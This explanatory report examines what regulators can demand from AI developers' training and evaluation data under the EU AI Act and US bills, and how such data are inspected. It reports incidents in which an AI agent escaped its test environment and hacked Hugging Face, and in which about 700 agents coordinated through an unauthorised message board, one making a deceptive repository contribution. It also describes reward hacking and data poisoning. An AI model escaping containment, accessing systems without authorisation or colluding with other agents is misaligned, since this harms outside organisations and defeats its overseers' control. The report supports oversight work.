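# What a regulator can learn from an AI developer's training and evaluation data

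## The data a regulator can demand, and under what powers

Training data are the text, code, images and other material from which developers build an artificial intelligence model. Evaluation data are the questions they test the model with and the records of its performance. Companies have mostly kept both private, apart from what their researchers chose to publish. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, now lets public authorities demand some of this material, and bills in the US Congress would give American officials or auditors their own rights of access. Access is useful because much of a model's behaviour comes from its data, and some faults are hard to see from outside. For example, a model may score highly on a test only because the answers were in its training data, and a medical system may work badly for patients whose cases rarely appear in that data.

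What an authority can find out depends on which data it gets, and a modern model leaves several quite different kinds behind.

### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining. Software adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of material called the pretraining corpus. A token is usually a word or part of one. Dolma, an open corpus cited in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), holds three trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 17,000 years. Dolma is a research corpus from an earlier generation of models, and the leading companies mostly keep the size of theirs private, so three trillion is better read as a minimum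 than as a typical figure.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers go on to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning data are smaller, curated examples, together with human or AI ratings of which answers are better. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard form for the examples: a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y the response the developer wants. Training minimises

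L = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) ],

which means that it raises the probability the model π assigns to each token of the wanted response, given the question and the tokens before it. Whoever holds the pairs therefore holds everything that this step teaches.

The apparent size of a dataset depends heavily on whether it is counted in examples or tokens. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used a deliberately small set of 38,374 examples, and gives about 10 million for the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra and 22 million for another, Kolibri. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes only about 100,000 examples, but each is the record of an AI agent working through a long task, and they average 45,000 tokens. The total is 4.5 billion tokens, still less than a six-hundredth of Dolma. A regulator that asks a developer only for the number of examples will learn very little about how much data there is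 to examine. It should also ask where the examples came from. *Avalon-M1* collected its examples from GLM-5.2, another developer's model, and that developer holds GLM-5.2's training data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding high scores on tasks. A task, together with its tools and its grader, is called a reinforcement-learning environment. The grader is the program, model or person that scores each attempt. The stored dataset at this stage can be just a list of questions. During training, the model produces its own attempts, the grader scores them, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely in future. So most of the text that shapes the model is created during the training run, and it survives only if the developer keeps the logs. A company could answer a demand for "the training data" with the questions alone and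 leave out the attempts, the scores and the grader, where most problems at this stage would show up. Some graders are also hard to reproduce. *Avalon-M1* used GLM-5.2 to grade tasks with a written marking scheme, and anyone who wanted to reproduce those scores would need the marking scheme and the same version of that model.

Few published counts of environments and attempts exist, but a rough calculation gives the scale. If there are 10,000 tasks, with sixteen attempts at each and 45,000 tokens per attempt, as in the agent records above, one pass through the tasks produces 7.2 billion tokens.

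Developers also test the model during and after training. The set of questions or tasks they use, called an evaluation set, is often tiny. GPQA, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 448 questions. The evaluation transcripts can be much longer. Each transcript is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the prompts, the model's actions, the tool outputs, any visible reasoning and the score. Ten attempts at each of 500 long tasks, again at 45,000 tokens per attempt, produce 225 million tokens, which would take one person between five and six working years to read.

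Regulators have four main faults to look for in all this:

- Contamination is the presence of evaluation questions, answers or close variants in the training data.
- Poisoning is the deliberate placing of examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves.
- A coverage gap is a group, language, situation or risk that a dataset represents too thinly to support the claims made from it.
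- Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or task instead of doing what the task intended.

The data a regulator needs depends on the fault it is looking for. To check for contamination, an examiner has to compare the evaluation set with the training data. Reward hacking shows up mainly in transcripts and training logs, and the pretraining corpus is of little help in finding it. A legal power that covers only some kinds of data therefore limits which faults the regulator can find.

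### High-risk systems in the EU: a right to the datasets

The AI Act is binding law across the EU. Its clearest right to data covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in a listed sensitive use such as hiring, credit or medical devices. Paragraph 12 of *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to give market surveillance authorities "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets they used to develop such a system. These authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules. (Validation data are examples that developers hold back during training to compare versions.) The authority may get this access remotely, for instance through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. The financial supervisor normally fills this role for a bank's credit model, and a data protection authority or similarly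 independent body does so for several uses in policing and border control.

An authority's "full" access to the data is limited to what is relevant and necessary for its tasks, and confidentiality duties apply to whatever it obtains. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

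This wording fits a system trained once on a labelled dataset better than it fits a language model. Fine-tuning pairs are clearly training data, and an evaluation set is clearly testing data. The status of transcripts is less clear because they record a test's outputs rather than its inputs, though an authority could try to claim them as documentation. A provider might also argue that a grader is a program and should fall under the stricter rule for source code. The authority could reply that this rule concerns the code of the high-risk system itself, and that the grader is never part of the system on sale. An authority can avoid the argument by naming transcripts and graders in its request.

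The larger obstacle is that the AI Act's high-risk obligations have been postponed. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it moved the obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

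According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 74 is in Chapter IX, so the right to datasets arguably applies already, but it would be of little use yet. Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Section 2 contains the requirements an authority would be checking. Until those apply, a regulator has no obvious system to ask about and no duty to test it against, so it should not plan on using Article 74(12) before December 2027.

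Suppose that date has passed, and a small firm sells a hiring tool built on a language model it rents from a large developer. The national authority can demand the small firm's fine-tuning data and test sets. The large developer holds the pretraining corpus but is not the hiring tool's provider. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the underlying model, paragraph 3 of *Article 75*, in the Commission's edition, lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, for that information. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, only what it considers relevant to compliance, so the authority gets much less than full access.

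Different rules apply when one company makes both the model and the tool. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole charge of most such systems, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For the systems in its charge, the new *Article 75a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the Office the Article 74(12) power over datasets. The Office can make a "simple request", which the company may decline to answer, but an incorrect or misleading answer can bring a fine. It can instead issue a formal decision, under which the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. The company can challenge that decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

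Article 75a goes further in some respects than the right to datasets. Officials may enter business premises, examine data on any medium and take copies. They may order a company to retain all data and documents they need to judge compliance, including training logs that a developer would otherwise delete. They may bring in outside experts and, where they find non-compliance, recover their full costs. These powers are not limited to high-risk systems, so officials could already use them to investigate whether an ordinary chatbot breaches the Act's transparency rules or prohibitions. However, they may enter premises only in the Union, and developers keep many of the relevant servers elsewhere.

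On its wording alone, the Article 74(12) power may reach the pretraining corpus of a company that builds a hiring tool on its own model, because the company used that corpus to develop the system. But the Act has separate rules for models, and the company would argue that the authority needs only the data relevant to hiring.

### General-purpose models: documents, and access to the model

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay for high-risk systems does not directly affect these powers. No provision in this part of the Act explicitly grants access to datasets.

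*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must draw up, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

"Any additional information" is broad enough to include a dataset, but the information must be "necessary", so the Commission has to connect its request to one of the provider's duties. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate large-scale risks. If the AI Office suspects that a published summary omits a major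 source, it can argue that only the corpus would settle the matter. The company will answer that a sample would be enough, or a manifest (a complete list of the files with their sizes, versions, sources and cryptographic fingerprints). The company may well be right, and the Office should expect to explain why a smaller request would fail before it asks for everything. The Office can more easily justify a request for evaluation transcripts, because a provider's claim to have assessed a risk rests directly on them.

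*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. For these evaluations, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The text mentions code but not data, nearly reversing the order for high-risk systems.

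*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which is also binding law, sets out the details. Its Article 2 allows access through APIs, internal access, and access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The list does not mention datasets, but the access may include, without being limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

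That phrase arguably covers datasets. Some employees of an AI developer can open and search the training data and read the logs of past evaluations, and a Commission expert with the same permissions could do the same. The list is expressly open-ended, and "internal access" is not defined. Article 2 also rules out constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and an evaluator who cannot search the training data for test questions will struggle to judge how meaningful a score is.

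The case against looks stronger. Every item on the list spells out a right of access to a model, and in ordinary usage a model consists of its weights and the code that runs them, not the data used to make it. On that view, employee-level access means working with the model as deeply as staff do, for instance without the safety filters that customers face. The same objection applies to a later paragraph, which grants access to "all the elements" of the model. The Act's drafters wrote "data sets" in Article 74 when they meant datasets. An implementing regulation can only carry out the Act, so if Article 92 gives access to the model alone, the Commission cannot add the training data through such a regulation.

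The employee clause may cover evaluation tools and logs, since staff use them to run and test the model and an outside evaluator would need them for the same work. For the pretraining corpus, the AI Office would have a stronger case under Article 91, with the employee clause as a supporting argument at most.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their duties on systemic risk. The Commission later confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name, mostly about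 safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star. The requests are a preliminary step that could lead to a formal investigation.

The fullest account of the Commission's requests is Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their systems and buildings, and how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing the model. It also asked how much access they give outside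 evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. A company that ignores a request can expect another one and then a fine. Fines for breaches of the Act go up to 3 per cent of annual turnover.

These questions are about practices, and companies can answer them in prose. None of the accounts mentions a demand for a corpus, a grader or a transcript. That fits the European Commission's stated approach. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission FAQ, calls technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Staffing may also be a reason. Lawfare cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose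 models by 2030.

Two incidents from the summer show what more demanding requests might concern. During testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the Commission's inquiries to the two companies as the first test of how far the rules reach. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. Since both happened in tests, the most useful evidence would be the evaluation transcripts, which record each step the agent took and what its tools returned. If the Act does not cover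 the incidents, however, the Office cannot show that it needs those transcripts to assess compliance, so it cannot demand them under Article 91.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Both American texts are still proposals. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, deals more directly with data. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. On request, developers would have to hand over the materials the programme needs, which "may include" the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

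"Data used to train" an AI system fairly clearly covers the pretraining corpus and fine-tuning data, and probably the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The list omits evaluation data, probably because the programme would run its own tests, some of them classified, and so produce its own transcripts. An official could still ask for the developer's evaluation data, because "may include" leaves the list open. But a regulator needs the developer's own evaluation sets and transcripts to check the safety claims the developer has already made, and the bill leaves their inclusion to interpretation.

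The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a US House bill from Representative Obernolte dated July 2026, would rely mostly on private auditors to inspect developers. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

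The bill's access clauses for auditors and verifiers are similar. Auditors would get the materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work, and verifiers would get them unredacted. Neither clause mentions datasets. Whether an auditor could open the pretraining corpus would depend on the claim under examination. If a developer's framework relied on having removed dangerous biology from the corpus, an auditor could hardly confirm the removal without inspecting the corpus. For most other claims in such a framework, the evaluation transcripts would matter more, and these clearly count as records. The bill would let developers restrict auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on company premises. Security rules for verifiers would have to be narrowly tailored, and verifiers' reports would have to describe any material limit on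 their access.

The government would mostly see data through verifiers and auditors. The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could demand a verifier's unredacted report and its supporting materials, which the developer and verifier would have to keep for at least five years. For the yearly audit, they could demand only a redacted report. These clauses would therefore not give officials access to a dataset that no verifier had requested, although the department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. The bill would also bar states from adding their own audit or transparency duties on catastrophic AI risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this clause.

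## Where the data are examined: delivery, secure rooms and remote queries

A regulator with a right to a dataset still has to decide where to examine it. It can take a copy, send inspectors to the developer's premises, query the data over a network, or write analysis code for the developer to run. These arrangements differ mainly in who controls the data and the computers during the inspection.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | What the inspector can run | What leaves the developer | What the developer can see |
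|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered copy | Authority and developer | Anything the authority's computers can handle | The whole dataset | Only the request |
| Inspection on the premises | Developer | Programs the developer allows on its machines | Approved notes and results | Who came, for how long and, if it keeps logs, every search |
| Remote queries | Developer | Queries the interface supports | Answers | Every query, if it keeps logs |
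| Code sent to the developer | Developer | Programs the developer agrees to run | Results the developer returns | The code, before it runs |

Copying text is physically easy. At about four bytes per token, the three trillion tokens of Dolma take up roughly 12 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, and the 4.5 billion tokens of agent records mentioned earlier fit on a memory stick. Images and video need far more space. An authority with its own copy can run any analysis it likes and repeat it a year later, without revealing its suspicions to the developer. But it must supply the computers and search tools, keep the data safe, and verify that the developer sent everything.

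Inspectors on the premises avoid the storage problem and can ask the company's engineers what a folder contains. But they work on machines the company has set up, and they can take away only what the company allows.

Remote access, which Article 74 of the AI Act expressly allows, saves inspectors from travelling. It suits questions that a regulator can state in advance, such as how many documents come from a particular website. It is much worse for exploring the data if the interface returns only counts, because an inspector who finds something odd cannot read the surrounding text. The developer can also limit the number of queries per minute, and if it logs the queries, it can work out what the regulator suspects.

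Sending code reveals the most about what the regulator is looking for, since the developer's staff will want to read a program before they run it on confidential data. A developer that knew which test questions the regulator was searching for could delete them first or return a false result. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a related fraud with about 1,500 small classifiers. For some queries, the simulated developer reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor's ability to detect the switch depended mainly on how far it could see into the model's internal layers, and less on extra queries and computing. A dataset has no internal layers, but a regulator that sends code has a similar weakness if it sees only the final answer. It should at least be able to open a sample of the underlying records and watch the code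 run.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have tested the secure room. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other newspapers and several groups of authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs all wanted to find their own work in the training data.

Authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates reached an agreement with OpenAI to inspect its training data. Futurism called it the first time the company had let an outside party view that data. According to a press report quoted in the forum thread *Open AI to show its work*, the data would be on a secured computer in OpenAI's San Francisco office, with no internet or network connection. Reviewers had to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitor's log, and they could not bring in their own phones, cameras or computers. OpenAI might lend them a computer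 for notes. At the end of each day, the authors' lawyers could copy those notes to another device while company representatives watched. Nobody could copy any of the training data.

The newspapers waited longer for access. Most of what is public about their inspection comes from their own motion for sanctions, filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The Times served its first requests in February 2024, including one for a list of every data sample in the training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection, and the two sides negotiated over the terms for five months. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox" in a single room in San Francisco, with laptops that it would provide. The judge asked why it would be more efficient for the newspapers to do the searching, but ordered the sandbox.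 The newspapers say that working there took dozens of emails and calls and numerous trips across the country.

OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two dedicated virtual machines to search its training data, according to a letter to the court quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers wrote that on 14 November 2024 OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of them. Notebookcheck reports that the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours collecting the material and that they described the deletion as accidental. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the newspapers could no longer use the results to show where their articles appeared in the training sets.

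OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly storing its searches. According to OpenAI, no data were lost and the Times only had to run the searches again.

Even on OpenAI's account, one configuration change on a machine it had provided wiped the folder structure of searches stored by its opponent, the Times, which had to run them again. Inspectors would normally keep a backup, but rules against taking copies out of the room make that difficult. A regulator should therefore insist on storage for its programs and results that the developer's engineers cannot alter. If the developer worries about leaks, the storage can be encrypted and stay in the building.

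The newspapers' more serious complaint is that OpenAI could search its data all along. According to L'Orient Today, their filing relies on an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony that the company had already searched for their articles several times. The public version of the motion redacts that testimony, so outsiders cannot check how closely those searches matched what the newspapers wanted. In a statement carried by the Free Speech Center, OpenAI accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. By the newspapers' count, the dispute over this evidence had already taken at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge told both sides to propose a briefing schedule. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling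 on the main question of fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A regulator can avoid a similar dispute over searches by asking the developer, before booking a secure room, what tools it has for searching the dataset, which searches it has already run for its lawyers or its own researchers, and what they found. The AI Office can put these questions in a formal request. If a good index already exists, the inspectors should use it, and then test it with documents they know to be in the data.

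### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was faster and received more cooperation, but OpenAI set many of its terms. The primary report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

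The three researchers agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, bringing the total to eighteen person-days. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The company also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The adequacy of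 the safeguards, the company's planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training were also out of scope. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets, which the company assembled. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection tends to miss agents that took part in ways the company had not thought to search for. The researchers pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts from the test that contained the message board's address. An outsider can state and test this rule, which makes the transcripts much better evidence. The change led the researchers to expand and revise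 their report substantially. A regulator should ask for the selection rule along with the data, or preferably write its own.

They also could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The team could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the test with, for instance, different instructions.

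The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading and much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself one of the models in the incident, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another described an attacker's deceptive contribution to a private code repository without making clear that it was malicious. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An authority can reduce this risk by running a second analysis with another company's model, if it can bring that model to the data.

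How fast the team could process the transcripts also depended on OpenAI. At first the limit was 40 million tokens a minute, and by the last visit OpenAI had raised it to 400 million. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one pass through 1,300 of them would take nearly three hours at the first rate and about sixteen minutes at the second. For a team with two days on site, a low limit would have ruled out many of the questions it wanted to ask about the whole set. Regulators that negotiate remote or on-site access should get the processing rate in writing.

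Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the private version. The researchers state on the cover that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but that they stand by their findings.

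Goyal and colleagues cite these terms as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after a serious incident. The arrangement still produced a detailed account within a month, which no legal process described so far has matched. Its main limitation is that it depended on the company's consent. An authority with formal powers would set its own questions and dates and not need the company's approval for its findings, although it would still have to protect business secrets when publishing them.

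### What developers fear, and the rules that answer them

Developers have good reasons to resist handing over copies of their data. How they choose, mix and filter their sources is a valuable trade secret, and a competitor could learn a lot from a few pages of totals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

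Personal data raise a different problem, because masking them can damage the evidence. The newspapers suing OpenAI also wanted records of ChatGPT's conversations, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws required deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The company eventually gave access to 20 million, after removing or masking personal details, under controls meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant ones. The newspapers complain that OpenAI redacted so heavily that the sample became "unusable". In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI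 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A regulator checking a training set for private medical records faces the same difficulty, since masking the names may remove what it is looking for.

A pretraining corpus is also full of other people's copyrighted work, and delivering it creates one more copy. Transcripts of cybersecurity tests can contain working attack methods, and evaluation sets for biological risk can contain hazardous questions and answers. If an authority collected all this from the 30 or more companies the AI Office wrote to in August, its store would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services and criminals. A single breach there could expose the data of every one of those companies.

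The AI Act addresses these concerns mainly through Article 78, which requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and delete them once they are no longer needed. The Union's treaties also bind EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 extends these duties to the independent experts it appoints. The Commission must consider each expert's financial and contractual ties to the developer over at least the previous twelve months, and whether the expert has proper security procedures. Experts must declare their interests, and a developer can object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

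The same regulation gives the Commission a reason to keep data off its own files. If the Commission sends a company preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company can ask for access to the file. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may then see every document without redactions, under terms that forbid them to pass the contents on. The Commission can withhold particular documents only in exceptional circumstances. So if it had put a competitor's dataset on the file for comparison, the company's advisers could read it. It is safer to leave the dataset where it is and file the results, with enough extracts to support them.

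The regulator also has secrets to protect, including its test questions and the names of the sources it suspects. Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission have a provider's logging switched off, but it covers access to the model, so an inspector searching a corpus may have to negotiate the same protection. Switching off logs also conflicts with ordinary security practice. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and which files they opened, so that a company can investigate a leak. The authority can meet both needs by keeping the detailed log and letting the developer see only who connected and when, unless there is a leak to investigate.

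Companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For the most sensitive AI material, they suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, minimum necessary permissions, review rooms and escorts. These measures weaken the argument that secrecy makes inspection impossible, but a trade-off remains. Even for a company's own auditors, access to logs and code makes their conclusions more reliable but also increases the security risk, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

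For small datasets such as fine-tuning examples, a copy on an offline computer is usually worth the risk, because the authority can then examine the data without the developer watching. It is usually better to inspect a pretraining corpus in place, because it is the hardest data to secure and the inspectors will probably need the developer's search tools.

### Tools that hide the data or the question

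Several technical methods are meant to let a regulator learn something from data it never sees. In the simplest, the developer provides made-up records with the same structure as the real ones, and the inspector writes and tests a program on them. The developer's staff review the program, run it on the real data and release the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software for this and piloted it with online platforms. The method works for questions with a short numerical answer, but the inspector cannot browse the data, and the developer can see what the inspector is asking.

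Trusted hardware can also hide the regulator's question from the developer. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also issues a signed statement of which program is running. In principle, a developer could load its corpus and a regulator its secret test questions, and both would receive only the number of matches. The signed statement does not show whether the developer loaded the genuine corpus. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. A regulator could reasonably try an enclave on a fine-tuning set now, but should not plan to inspect a whole pretraining corpus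 with one.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what an answer can reveal about any single record. A method M that answers queries satisfies it, with parameter ε, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Under differential privacy, when the parameter ε is small, any given answer to a query is almost equally likely whether or not a particular record is in the data. For a count, the standard method is to add random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect people in its published tables from the 2020 census.

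If a regulator chooses ε = 0.1 and asks how many examples in a fine-tuning set are in Maltese, the noise added to the answer has a standard deviation of about 14. If the true answer is 4,000, the regulator still learns nearly everything it wanted, so differential privacy suits the search for coverage gaps. If the regulator asks whether one particular test question is in the data, the true answer is 0 or 1, and the noise is too large to tell which. Checks for contamination and small-scale poisoning often require information about a single record, which differential privacy is designed to conceal.

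Repeated queries weaken the guarantee further. In the simplest accounting the ε values add up, so a hundred queries at 0.1 give a total of 10. One record could then change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. More careful accounting helps, but a regulator can still ask only a limited number of questions. The method also doesn't protect trade secrets, because a company's mixture of sources is a set of totals, and differential privacy leaves large totals almost unchanged.

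### Staff, computing and the example of medicines

Every arrangement needs people who can carry it out. Lawfare describes the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess those models as even smaller. The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could draw on a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases. The 2026 amendments have since given the AI Office many more systems to supervise. Independence checks may shrink the pool of evaluators further, since many of them have worked with the companies they would examine. The AI Act requires each member state to give its national authorities adequate staff, money and technical resources, and to report on these resources every two years.

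The Hugging Face investigation gives a rough idea of what the work itself costs. It used $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript. A similar exercise at 30 companies would take $12 million of computing and 540 person-days on site, or about two and a half years of one person's work. That leaves out preparation, writing and the time of the company's staff (nine OpenAI researchers spoke with the team in some depth). On these figures, an authority would spend more on computing than on salaries. OpenAI paid for the computing in this case, but a regulator can hardly accept that from a company it may have to fine, so it needs its own budget.

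More computing can sometimes make up for restricted access. When Goyal and colleagues simulated audits for unequal treatment of two groups, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's analysis model mattered more than access to the audited model's internals. An authority that cannot get access to a model's internals for a fairness check may therefore do nearly as well by negotiating a higher query limit.

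Medicines regulation offers an example of routine access to raw data. The US Food and Drug Administration generally receives patient-level data from the trials that support an application, and its statisticians can rerun the company's main analyses and try others. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to test whether receiving raw data would improve its assessments.

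The American practice depends on conditions that AI regulators mostly lack. A clinical trial usually has hundreds or thousands of patients, so a reviewer can handle the complete dataset on an ordinary computer. Companies must submit the data in a standard format, which lets the agency reuse its software from one drug application to the next. They also need approval before they can sell the drug, so delay harms them more than it harms the regulator. The EU requires no such approval for general-purpose models, and developers store training data and transcripts in their own formats. A standard format for fine-tuning data and evaluation transcripts would be the easiest of these conditions to copy, and inspectors would no longer have to spend the first days of every visit working out what the files mean.

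## Checking that the data are complete and genuine

Before an authority analyses a dataset, it needs to know that the data are complete and unaltered. Suppose a developer hands over 60 per cent of a training corpus, and a search finds no test questions in it. The questions may all be in the other 40 per cent, or the developer may have removed them before delivery. The authority can still act on a fault it finds in partial data, but it cannot rely on a clean result from partial or altered data.

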